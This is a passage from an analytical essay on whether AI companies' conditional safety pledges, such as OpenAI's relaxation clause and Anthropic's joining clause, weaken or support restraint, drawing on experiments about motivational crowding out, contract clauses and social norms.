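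People seem to dislike such admissions. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compares people who say lying is sometimes okay with people who say it is never okay and then lie anyway. Across six studies with 3,545 participants, openly allowing exceptions often damaged a person's reputation more than hypocrisy did. In one study, 1,021 participants read about a fictional candidate for local office who had lied about his campaign funding. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average willingness to vote for him was 3.01 if he had condemned all lying and 2.36 if he had allowed for exceptions. They rated him as more hypocritical but also more moral when he had condemned all lying.

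A follow-up with 564 participants recorded opinions before and after the lie came out and added a candidate who had said nothing about honesty. The figures are again average willingness to vote.

| What the candidate had said about lying | Before the lie came out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It is never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 |
| It is sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 |
| Nothing | 4.72 | 3.24 |

Being caught lying hurt the absolutist far more than it hurt the candidate who had allowed for exceptions, but the absolutist still did better overall. Most of the damage to the flexible candidate came from saying he might make exceptions, before anyone knew he had lied. A candidate who stayed silent did about as well as the absolutist. These voters apparently didn't treat silence as a bad sign, though Bénabou and Tirole's sophisticated audience would have.

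These results support the critics on an important point, because they suggest that people expect less of a speaker who states an exception. Participants rated the flexible candidate as less likely to be honest in future, and this explained their moral judgements better than hypocrisy did. Only 10% of a laboratory sample thought that lying was never okay, though 29% would have said so in public to gain trust. In later studies, even people who thought lying was sometimes okay rated others lower for saying so.

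However, the wording of the exception made a large difference. In another experiment, 598 participants received a message from someone with an incentive to deceive them and chose whether to rely on it or pay to check it. They relied on 29% of senders who had said lying was sometimes okay, 45% of those who had said it was rarely okay and 46% of those who had said it was never okay. If the result carries over to companies, a developer might lose little trust by announcing a narrow exception but much more by announcing a vague one.

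The experiments are less helpful to critics on whether an unconditional promise serves the people who rely on it. In the election studies, all the candidates told the same lie, so any extra trust in the absolutist came from what he said about lying. Huppert and colleagues have explained why a company might prefer to promise too much, but not shown that its employees or the public would be better off believing the promise. Their participants were also judging strangers' attitudes to lying, whereas a rival developer has much better evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic will do.

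False promises may also do harm beyond the people they deceive. The University at Buffalo (2025) describes a game-theory model by Schaefer and Jeffers in which two people want to cooperate, but one may only pretend to share the other's norm. If pretending draws harsh enough blame, people send honest signals. If the blame is too mild, Schaefer says, "you have a breakdown in the integrity of moral communication", and people who would cooperate can no longer identify each other.

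False promises about distant dangers can be hard to deter. Suppose a false promise earns a company 3 units of goodwill. To make lying unprofitable, blame must remove more than 6 units if the chance of discovery is one half, and more than 30 if it is one in ten. The chance could be low for a company that promises to pause at some future threshold, because it may never reach the threshold or may revise the promise first. That favours stating the condition at the outset. It also gives critics a reason not to be too forgiving when a company revises a promise after receiving credit for it.

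### Why a threat has to be public

A condition can deter rivals only if they know about it before they act. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival gains 5 by dropping its safeguards while everyone else keeps theirs. If the others respond by dropping theirs, the rival loses 1, because it has no advantage left and the world is more dangerous. A rival that thinks there is an even chance of a response expects to gain 2, so it goes ahead. If a published clause raises its estimate to 90%, it expects to lose 0.4 and has a reason to keep its safeguards. A developer that kept the same intention private would not have deterred the rival, and would then have to decide whether to carry it out.

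In this example, the rival must think a response at least 83% likely before it is deterred. OpenAI's clause may not make a response seem that likely, since OpenAI has said only that it "could" adjust. Confirming what the rival has done also takes time, so the careful verification that makes the clause hard to abuse also makes it a weaker deterrent. If the rival's advantage would last a year and OpenAI took three months to respond, the rival would gain 1.25 in those months and lose 0.75 over the rest of the year, so it would come out ahead even if it were certain of the response. Only a response within two months would deter it.

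OpenAI doesn't present the clause as a threat. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival even after relaxing its own safeguards, which would leave the rival with part of its advantage. Deterrence is therefore better seen as a possible benefit of the clause than as OpenAI's reason for writing it.

The previous section's rule can accommodate this benefit with one more term. A developer now restrains itself if

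v + s·q + d ≥ c

where d is its gain from deterring rivals. As long as it holds back, rivals that have announced they will match a lapse have no occasion to relax, and the developer avoids whatever it would lose if they did. After the fall in expectations and the loss of some of the sense of duty, the other terms came to 3.3 against a cost of 4. Restraint survives if d is at least 0.7. If only expectations had fallen, the total would have been 3.8, and a d of 0.2 would have been enough.

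One way to estimate d is to multiply the chance that rivals would respond by what the developer would lose if they did. For d to reach 0.7, the developer must think a response at least 70% likely if it would lose 1, but only 35% likely if it would lose 2. A developer that feared a general collapse of safeguards could therefore have a strong reason to hold back even if it doubted its rivals' threats.

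Critics can accept the formula and still object to the exchange. A sense of duty restrains a developer whether or not anyone is watching, but d depends on rivals finding out. It therefore does little to deter lapses in the security of model weights or in the internal use of unreleased models, which outsiders can hardly see. It also does nothing once a rival has relaxed its safeguards despite the threat, and a developer that then responds in kind adds to the danger for the public. The developer could instead publicise the lapse and press for regulation, which would punish the rival without lowering anyone's safeguards.

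Some rivals may also be impossible to deter. A company that expects to lose the race under the current rules may prefer a race without safeguards, even if every other company drops them too. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity. Those companies have the most to gain from relaxing their safeguards first, so they are the ones a threat would most need to deter.

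A developer can instead use a joining clause to offer its rivals a reward. In its main joining clause, Anthropic promises strict safeguards if all its frontier competitors have them. This gives a rival that wants a more careful industry some reason to tighten its own safeguards, but the reason may be weak, because the promise takes effect only if all the other competitors do the same. Suppose there are four such rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of meeting the terms. Once one has met them, the chance that the other three will too is only 34%. Karnofsky regards Anthropic's terms about competitors as a way to signal intentions, with modest benefits and modest drawbacks.

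### The analogy with price matching

Shops make a similar announcement when they promise to match any competitor's price. Economists have long suspected that this promise can keep prices high. Suppose two shops each sell 100 washing machines a month at $500. Each machine costs them $400, so each shop earns $10,000. If one cuts its price to $480 and wins all the customers, it sells 200 machines and earns $16,000. But if both shops have promised to match any price, the other shop keeps its customers and the one that cut its price earns only $8,000, so neither has a reason to cut its price first.

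A relaxation clause could discourage developers from cutting safeguards, much as a price-matching guarantee discourages rivals from cutting prices, and here the public would benefit from the lack of competition. But the guarantee works because matching is immediate and nearly automatic, since shoppers look for lower prices and insist on the refund. No customer can require OpenAI to relax its safeguards, and OpenAI may take months to find out that a rival has weakened its own.

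Small obstacles can make the guarantee ineffective even in a shop. In the example, cutting prices becomes profitable again once more than a quarter of the other shop's customers would rather go to the cheaper shop than fill in a form to claim the lower price. Economists also have a more innocent explanation for these guarantees, which is that a shop with low costs uses one to convince people its prices are low. Guarantees would then accompany low prices without having raised any. A developer might likewise publish a relaxation clause because it is confident it will never need it, in which case a long period without any relaxation would be poor evidence that the clause had deterred anyone.

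Shops also feel no duty to keep their prices high, so a guarantee can't weaken one. The comparison gives some reason to think d could be positive, but no evidence about whether a published condition lowers v.

### Advocates who ask for conditions

Some of the people who most want AI development to stop have asked companies for conditional pledges. During a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, protesters called on the company to say publicly that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did too. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a later round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first. The United States and China would then agree to one, and an international pause would follow. He pointed out that none of these steps involves the United States pausing unilaterally.

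*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Krueger's plan to show how often people misunderstand such proposals. One speaker keeps suggesting a mutual, verifiable agreement with China, while the other keeps attacking a unilateral pause that nobody has proposed. The campaign group PauseAI, which the dialogue also quotes, primarily wants an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign. Yudkowsky, who had no faith in Anthropic's original policy, wants enough major powers to "express willingness to halt" that no country would fall behind by stopping.

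These advocates evidently don't think that a condition always turns a duty into a bargain. One attraction of a conditional pledge for them is that an executive who believes pausing alone would be futile can still sign it honestly. Another is that if every leading company signed, each would learn that the others were willing to stop, and governments could no longer assume that the industry would resist a pause on any terms.

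Their example supports joining clauses more than relaxation clauses. A company that has never promised to pause takes on a new obligation when it offers to pause with its rivals. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic objected to conditions that loosened or replaced promises the companies had already made. Someone could therefore consistently support Krueger's plan and oppose OpenAI's clause.

A conditional pledge can also commit a company to very little. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing to pause, the chance that all four agree is about 6%. The company could sign, enjoy the credit and expect never to have to stop. Even if every company signs, a pause might not follow, because companies that each promise to stop once the others have stopped can all carry on as before. If each instead promises to stop once the others have made the same promise, they must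 all pause as soon as the last one signs.

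## Whether prices and contract terms drive out moral motives

An engineer might care less about restraint simply because she comes to see it as her company's side of a deal. This effect is called motivational crowding out. In the rule from the previous sections, a developer holds back if v + s·q + d ≥ c, and crowding out would lower v, the duty the developer feels regardless of what others do.

Experimenters can't observe v directly. They see only what people do, which a penalty affects in several ways at once. It gives people a reason to behave better, and it may also change what they believe about one another, as a controlling contract does in Sliwka's model. Results in which a penalty makes behaviour worse are therefore the most informative, because the incentive alone should have improved it. Even then, experimenters have to rule out explanations based on information.

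### Fines for late parents

The most famous example concerns parents who collect their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, they had six randomly selected centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late. The other four centres never had a fine. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason.

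| Late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled while the fine applied and stayed high after it was removed. If safety norms worked the same way, a company that published a condition and later changed its mind couldn't restore the old norm by deleting the condition. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of altruists and egoists who all want social approval. In the model, introducing a financial incentive can reduce contributions to a common good, and withdrawing it may reduce them further.

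Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and can't decide between them from their data. The first doesn't depend on conscience. The parents' contract gave a closing time but didn't say what would happen if they came late, so parents may have feared that their child would lose their place if they were late repeatedly. Once there was a fine, they could infer that the manager planned nothing worse. They tested this over several weeks, and when the fine was removed they still had no reason to expect anything worse. In the second explanation, parents had thought the teacher was doing them a favour by staying late, and that they shouldn't abuse it. The fine turned her time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why parents didn't become more considerate again once the service was free.

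Only the story about favours involves crowding out. The story about information could still apply to AI companies, because a relaxation clause also fills a gap in what a developer knows about how its competitors would respond. A developer thinking of dropping its safeguards might have feared that competitors would campaign against it or lobby for emergency regulation. If it reads in OpenAI's policy that OpenAI might respond by relaxing too, it may conclude that it has less to fear, even if nobody's sense of duty has changed.

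The Haifa result also doesn't hold everywhere. In online surveys about the same situation, respondents said a fine would make them late less often, and they went back to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had designed the scheme with parents and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the harshest penalty. Deschamps and Pénin compare one year with the next, so they can't tell how much each of these features contributed.

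A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the moral motive. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money, but a partner had to do extra work. One group could default for free, a second owed the partner a small fine, and a third owed a fine in proportion to the extra work. The experimenters had also measured how much each participant cared about other people's payoffs. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the fines made selfish participants more likely to do the task and generous ones less likely.

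In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and this time it made the generous participants more reliable. Participants could treat money that went to the partner as payment for the extra work, but they had to see money that went to the experimenter as a penalty. Kornhauser and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the terms of a deal can by themselves weaken a moral motive, at least among people who already had one.

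Their result gives critics of relaxation clauses only mixed support. Generous participants worked less when the person they let down received compensation. The public receives nothing when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, so people at OpenAI can't easily think of the public as having sold its protection. But the laboratory average held up only because selfish participants worked to avoid the fine, and a relaxation clause has no fine to make up for any loss of motive among conscientious staff.

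### Paying for consent

Rewards can have a similar effect. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, surveyed residents of a Swiss community that the authorities were considering as a site for storing radioactive waste. Of those surveyed, 50.8% said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers added that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6%, even though the offers were several thousand dollars a year. When the interviewers raised the offer, only one person who had refused changed their mind.

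Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little sign that generous compensation had made the facility sound more dangerous, which is the obvious alternative explanation. They concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty and that the money interfered with this motive. Still, these were survey answers, and some residents may have said no because they thought accepting money would make them look corrupt.

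In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid participants 60 shekels to take part and asked them to solve 50 questions from an IQ test. People offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than people offered nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that a tiny price was very different from no price at all.

A joining clause in an AI policy resembles these offers more than a relaxation clause does, because it rewards rivals for tightening their safeguards. But the reward is greater care from Anthropic, which a rival's staff would already want for moral reasons if they wanted a careful industry. The Swiss residents were offered money for something they had been ready to do out of duty. The Swiss survey is therefore weak evidence that joining clauses would crowd out moral motives.

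### An ethical decision or a business decision

One set of experiments used a situation much closer to an AI company's. Participants in Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999) played managers in an industry whose factories released toxic gas. Under pressure from environmentalists, the firms had agreed to run expensive equipment that cleaned the gas, and each participant decided how far to comply. As with safety frameworks, restraint cost the firm money, protected outsiders and depended on an understanding among competitors. Some participants faced weak sanctions, under which a firm that broke the agreement probably wouldn't be caught and would pay only a small fine if it was. Others faced no sanctions.

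In the first two of three studies, participants cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none. In the second study, the sanctions also made them more likely to see their choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

Tenbrunsel and Messick explain this in two steps. A manager first judges what kind of decision she is facing, then reasons in the way that seems to suit it. A later review, *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* by Weber, Kopelman and Messick, puts the underlying question as "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A manager who thinks the decision is ethical is inclined to comply and gives little thought to the fine, but if she thinks it is a business decision, she works out whether complying is worth the money.

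Suppose running the equipment costs a firm $100,000 a year, and the fine for not running it is $200,000 with a one in ten chance of detection. The fine then costs the firm $20,000 on average, so a manager who makes this calculation saves $80,000 by polluting, while a manager who never makes it runs the equipment. Raising the fine to $2 million brings its average cost to $200,000, so the calculating manager complies too. Tenbrunsel and Messick's third study fits this account, since the strength of the sanctions mattered mainly to people who saw the decision as a business one.

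If a published condition had the same effect on people at AI companies, it would make them more sensitive to deterrence and less sensitive to duty. Under the rule with the deterrence term, the developer in the earlier example started with v at 2 and s·q at 2.4, a total of 4.4 against a cost of 4. If rivals now publish relaxation clauses that add 0.5 through deterrence and leave q unchanged, the total rises to 4.9, and the developer can lose up to 0.9 of its sense of duty before its restraint fails. If the clauses also reduce v from 2 to 1, the total falls to 3.9 and the developer stops holding back, even though the deterrent works as intended.

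It is less clear whether a clause like OpenAI's would change how people see the decision. Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants could weigh a fine against the cost of compliance. Under the clause, OpenAI's staff would face questions about safety, which they could answer without putting a price on anything. Still, a manager who wants to launch could present the comparison with rivals as ordinary competitive analysis.

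Information could also explain the experiment's result. Participants may take weak inspections as a sign that other firms are cheating, and might comply less for that reason while still regarding pollution as wrong. Tenbrunsel and Messick have evidence that participants changed their view of the decision, but their expectations of others could easily have changed at the same time.

### Writing the price of breach into a contract

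Legal scholars have studied what happens when a promise specifies the consequences of breaking it. If a builder abandons a job for a more profitable one, American contract law usually requires the builder to pay the customer's losses. The builder and customer can also agree on the sum in advance, in a liquidated-damages clause. If the sum is the same either way, an economist would expect the builder to be equally tempted to leave.

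Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, tested this with a series of online questionnaires. Participants imagined that they had agreed to a contract and then had the chance of a better deal, and they gave the smallest profit for which they would break the contract. The stories differed only in whether a clause in the contract or "the law of contracts" determined the damages. Participants whose contract had the clause were willing to breach for a smaller profit.

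In both versions people could break the promise and pay for it, and the main difference was whether the parties had written this into their contract. Defenders of relaxation clauses often argue that a clause adds nothing because everyone already knew companies might give way under pressure. Wilkinson-Ryan's participants could have reasoned the same way about contract law, but the written term still affected them.

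Their comments help to explain why. Some said that breaking the contract with the clause would be less of a moral problem because the other party wouldn't be caught unawares. In a later essay, *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract* (2012), Wilkinson-Ryan argues that most people regard a contract as a promise to perform, whatever the law allows. A damages clause signals that the parties have instead agreed to either perform or pay.

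On this reading, the clause changes what people think they promised but may leave their respect for promises as strong as before. Likewise, an OpenAI researcher could be as conscientious as ever and still think it acceptable to relax safeguards after a rival's careless release, because the company's policy now permits it. The researcher's conscientiousness would not make the public any safer in that case. Crowding out in the strict sense would also make the researcher careless about duties the clause doesn't mention, but Wilkinson-Ryan did not test for that.

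Many contract scholars consider this effect an advantage. *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages* (Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner, 2017) notes evidence that these clauses improve efficiency by crowding out moral scruples about breaking a contract when doing so is profitable, then describes a downside of the clauses. If the builder earns $10,000 more on the other job and pays the first customer's full loss of $6,000, the builder is $4,000 better off and the customer is no worse off. Scruples that kept the builder on the first job would prevent that gain. This defence doesn't apply to a relaxation clause, because OpenAI wouldn't compensate the people it exposed to more risk.

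In Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach*, 27.9% of participants refused to break a promise even for the highest payout offered, while others gave in once the payout was high enough. A company with a similar mix of staff might keep some firm objectors regardless of its policy. Their influence would depend on whether they could stop a release.

The main gap in the analogy is that a party to Wilkinson-Ryan's contracts can breach at any time by paying, whereas OpenAI needs a rival to lapse first. A closer experiment would use a contract that excused a builder for abandoning a job if a competitor had also abandoned one, and test whether the clause made people more willing to leave even when no competitor had. If it did, such a clause could do harm even if its trigger never occurred; otherwise, it would mainly affect behaviour in the circumstances it was written for.

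### Distrust and its aftermath

In other experiments, people react badly to a restriction because of who imposed it. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired an agent, who had 120 points, with a principal, who had none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received twice that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the decision open or require a minimum. When the available minimum was 10 points, agents gave less if the principal imposed it (17.5 points on average) than if the principal left them free (23.0).

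Wilkinson-Ryan points out that agents stayed fairly generous when the experimenters set the minimum themselves. The agents therefore seem to have resented the principal's distrust more than the limit. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) reports four repetitions with 476 participants, which found the same resentment, but it was usually too weak to cancel the benefit of having a minimum.

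A relaxation clause restricts only the company that writes it. Rivals might still take it as a sign of distrust, but they couldn't retaliate as directly as agents in the experiment, who could punish a distrustful principal by giving less. A developer that weakened its safeguards because it resented OpenAI's clause would mostly harm the public.

Later work suggests that some apparent losses of motivation are reactions to worse treatment. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) reports eight experiments in which an employer offered a wage and a worker chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort was worth 35 to the employer, and each unit above the first cost the worker 7. In some rounds the employer could offer only a wage, while in others the employer could add a fine for missing a target or a bonus for reaching it.

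The largest fine or bonus was 80, so it could make a selfish worker choose an effort of at most 12, which cost the worker 77. At that effort, the two players together gained 343. They could have gained 567 at an effort of 20, but that required goodwill from the worker. When the incentives were adequate, workers did no more than the incentives required, although they would do more without them. After the incentives ended, workers who had experienced them also cooperated less than they otherwise would have, and the drop was largest when the same pairs kept working together.

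Gächter and colleagues found that most of the drop came from employers offering lower wages. Workers responded to a given wage much as they had before, so they had kept their willingness to return a favour, even though the drop looks like a moral motive that failed to recover.

Under the rule, this resembles a fall in q more than a fall in v. If restraint among AI companies declines after one of them publishes a condition, the others may also be reacting to less restraint around them. A credible joint commitment might then restore restraint.

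### How common crowding out is

These examples are among the best known because they are surprising, so a reader who knows only them will overestimate how often incentives backfire. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments on how incentives interact with generosity, fairness and similar motives. They found that crowding out was common and that crowding in, where an incentive strengthens the moral motive, occurred less often. Even where crowding out occurs, an incentive can improve behaviour overall if its direct effect is large enough.

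Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give four ways in which an incentive can alter a motive. It may reveal something about the person who introduced it, suggest what kind of behaviour is appropriate, threaten people's sense of autonomy, or gradually shape the preferences they learn. A relaxation clause could plausibly alter motives in the first two ways. It does not obviously threaten anyone's autonomy, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect slow changes in what a profession teaches its new members.

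Averages across many studies are more reassuring. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from experiments in which individual and collective interests conflicted. Both rewards and punishments increased cooperation on average, so Tenbrunsel and Messick's weak sanctions look like an exception. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 studies from schools, workplaces and sport. People's interest in a task still predicted how well they did it when they were also rewarded, but less strongly when the reward depended directly on performance.

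Neither average is strong evidence about conditional restraint. In almost all of these studies, people stand to gain or lose money depending on whether they behave well, and that direct effect pushes the average up. A relaxation clause has no such effect unless it deters rivals. In addition, the second meta-analysis is about motivation to perform a task, which differs from a refusal to endanger other people.

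The cases of crowding in do suggest that a penalty can support a norm when people take it as a judgement that the conduct is wrong. The generous participants in the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues became more reliable when the fine could no longer be seen as compensation. In Asnières, parents had helped design the scheme and heard why lateness was unfair to staff, which Deschamps and Pénin think preserved or even reinforced their moral motive. METR's proposed escape clause somewhat resembles these penalties, since few people would mistake an admission of unsafe work for a normal business transaction.

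### Bankers and professional identity

None of this research deals with a professional norm. The closest well-known experiment is in Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal's *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), which recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Each tossed a coin ten times in private, reported the results online, and could earn about $20 for each winning toss. Nobody could check an individual's report, but honest reports should have averaged 50% winning tosses.

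Before the tosses, half of the bankers answered questions about their jobs, and the rest answered questions about everyday matters such as how much television they watched. The bankers asked about everyday matters reported 51.6% winning tosses, which is close to chance, while those asked about their jobs reported 58.2%. If the excess over 50% came entirely from lying, the bankers asked about their jobs misreported about 16% of their losing tosses, and the others about 3%. Employees in other industries did not become less honest after questions about their jobs, so Cohn and his colleagues blamed the business culture of banking.

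The experiment is relevant to AI because the same people seemed to apply different standards depending on which role they had in mind. If an occupation's norms can make its members less honest, presumably they can also make them more careful, and a company that changes those norms may change conduct it never supervises. But the experimenters only reminded bankers of a culture that already existed. They didn't change it, by publishing a clause or in any other way.

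The result also failed to generalise. *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found that reminding them of their profession did not significantly increase dishonesty. The original bank may have had an unusually bad culture, or the first result may have been partly luck, since each group had only about 64 people. Either way, results from one bank are weak evidence about bankers in general, and studies of bankers are probably weak evidence about AI engineers.

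### From individuals to companies

AI companies' situation differs from the one in this research in two ways. The first is that a relaxation clause doesn't charge anyone a price. A parent in Haifa could pay 10 shekels for an extra half-hour of day care on any afternoon. OpenAI can't buy permission to relax its safety requirements, and the closest thing to a payment in its clause is the embarrassment of announcing the adjustment. The clause applies only after a rival lapses, and until then OpenAI's staff have the same duties as before.

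Anthropic's main joining clause differs in this respect because its extra restraint will probably not be in force most of the time. If people do come to treat safety as one side of an exchange, they have more occasion to do so when a clause usually leaves them free than when it usually binds them. This comparison covers only the two kinds of clause, since Anthropic also keeps its existing protections whatever its rivals do.

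The second gap is between people and organisations. A company's moral motives are those of the people in it, so losing them could change what the company does only through those people's decisions. A security engineer might stop objecting to a shortcut, or a board member might stop asking for more tests. But some of the pressure on a company to hold back comes from laws, insurers, customers and investors. Crowding out would not affect that pressure, because it isn't moral motivation on the company's part.

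Lawyers and executives may also be less suggestible than participants in an online questionnaire. Wilkinson-Ryan accepts that the head of a very large company probably knows more contract law than most people and is more determined to make a profit, but she doubts that informal norms stop mattering in business. Companies often gain from generosity that no contract requires, and they can lose customers if people think they have broken their word. Law students in one of her surveys wanted a substantial premium before they would break a contract for profit, and many mentioned reputation.

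She also describes a 1963 study of Wisconsin businessmen by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, in which the informal norm was looser than the written contract. One lawyer told Macaulay that his clients objected when he called a cancelled order a breach of contract, because they didn't consider cancelling wrong. Experienced people in an industry can thus share an understanding that outsiders wouldn't guess from the documents. If people at the AI companies have always privately regarded safety promises as subject to competition, a published condition would only bring the text into line with their existing norm, but it could loosen the norm if they regarded the promises as binding.

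An experiment with AI engineers could get closer to the answer than any of those above. Each engineer would decide whether to approve a series of fictional models for release under one of two policies. The policies would have identical safeguards, but only one would contain a relaxation clause. Every rival in the scenario would be demonstrably careful, so the clause would never apply and would give nobody a reason to expect less of others. If the engineers with the clause still approved riskier models, that would be evidence that the wording itself had weakened their sense of duty.

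## Whether a stated condition changes what people expect of others

An engineer may show less restraint if she starts to expect less of it from others, even if her own sense of duty hasn't changed. Critics of relaxation clauses think that publishing one weakens restraint in this way, because readers conclude that dropping safeguards is common or that it is acceptable. People can hold either belief without the other, and experiments suggest that the two beliefs affect conduct differently.

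### What others do and what others approve of

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve of). The two can conflict, as when someone on a littered street believes that everybody drops litter and that everybody disapproves of it.

OpenAI's clause could lead readers to think that careless releases are likely and that a responsible company may acceptably relax its own safeguards in response. METR's proposed escape clause would also lower expectations of how companies will behave, but it would do less to suggest that relaxing safeguards is acceptable, because a company using it would have to say that its own work was no longer safe.

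A field experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona compared the two kinds of message. Prominent signs there warned that visitors were stealing 14 tons of fossilised wood a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such warnings made theft seem normal. Over five weekends, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths, rotated four signs among the paths and counted the missing pieces. During that time, 2,655 visitors passed through.

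| Message on the sign | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 7.92% |

The pattern fits the critics' fear, but the percentages come from small counts, about 5 pieces out of 300 for the best sign and 19 out of 240 for the worst, and one family could have taken several pieces. The experiment had no comparison without a sign, so it can't show whether the worst message increased theft or merely failed to reduce it. The difference between the two messages about past visitors could easily have been chance. The plea not to take wood did clearly better than the other three signs combined, which suggests that open disapproval can restrain people even where they know a rule is often broken.

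### What people infer from someone else's decision

The park's visitors could read about other people's behaviour on a sign. OpenAI didn't write that its rivals were about to drop their safeguards, so readers would have to infer this from its decision to publish a clause.

Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011), in *Sanctions that Signal*, tested whether people make such inferences. They put 243 participants in Siena into groups of three. Two members of each group chose an effort between 110 and 170, and each earned the lower of the two efforts minus 0.85 times their own. The third member earned a quarter of the lower effort. The groups played twice, and only the third member could see the first round's efforts before the second began. For the second round, the experimenters imposed a fine on some groups, and in some other groups they let the third member decide whether to impose it, at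 a small personal cost. The fine was half the amount by which a player's effort fell short of 170.

The fine should have been a strong incentive. Suppose a player is choosing between effort levels of 170 and 110. Without the fine, choosing 170 earns 25.5 if the partner also chooses 170, but loses 34.5 if the partner chooses 110. Choosing 110 earns 16.5 either way, so 170 is worthwhile only if the player is at least 85% sure that the partner will choose it too. The fine takes 30 from a player who chooses 110, so 35% confidence is enough.

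Effort rose when the experimenters imposed the fine. But when the third member chose it, Galbiati and colleagues found that players who had already made a fairly high effort did not do detectably better than players who faced no fine. The high-effort players apparently inferred that their partner had been slacking. Players who had made little effort responded about equally to both kinds of fine, presumably because they could assume the third member was targeting them.

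This inference was mostly mistaken. The third members imposed the fine in 29 of 49 groups, and they didn't noticeably single out the groups with low effort. The lower first-round effort in each group averaged 135 in the groups they fined and 138 in the others. Careful developers could make the same mistake about a relaxation clause. Even if OpenAI's lawyers had added it as a routine precaution, a rival might think that OpenAI knew something worrying. However, the comparisons among cooperative players had at most about twenty observations in each condition.

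Whether a decision counts as bad news also depends on what else the decision-maker could have done. Danilov and Sliwka (2013), in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?*, tested the idea behind Sliwka's model, that workers learn from a contract how other workers behave. An employer offered a worker either a fixed wage of €5 or incentive pay, which was €5 only if a project succeeded. The worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which set the percentage chance of success. In one version, employers chose the contract without information about earlier workers. In the other, they first saw how hard ten earlier workers had tried. The new workers knew that employers had seen these figures but didn't see them themselves.

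| Contract | Average effort, uninformed employer | Average effort, informed employer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 35.4 | 52.9 |
| Incentive pay | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| Fixed wage, when incentive pay costs the employer €2 | 28.5 | 41.8 |
| Incentive pay, when it costs the employer €2 | 46.9 | 35.0 |

When incentive pay cost nothing extra, most employers wanted it anyway, so workers learned little from an informed employer who chose it. An informed employer who turned it down had evidently seen trustworthy workers, and effort under the fixed wage rose by about half. When incentive pay cost €2, an employer who still chose it must have seen a lot of shirking. Workers then reduced their effort by a quarter, although their own pay was the same.

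By this reasoning, a relaxation clause is worse news if the company had good reasons to leave it out. OpenAI could expect criticism for its April 2025 clause, so readers might suspect that it had a specific worry about its rivals. If every developer had such a clause, an unconditional promise would be more surprising than a conditional one.

Danilov and Sliwka also repeated Falk and Kosfeld's experiment on control, in which a principal may require an agent to give up at least 10 points. With uninformed principals, agents gave an average of 24.7 points when unrestricted and 22.2 when restricted, a difference that could be due to chance. With informed principals, the averages were 20.8 and 16.2, a statistically significant difference. Restricted agents may therefore give less partly because they resent being distrusted and partly because of what they infer about other people.

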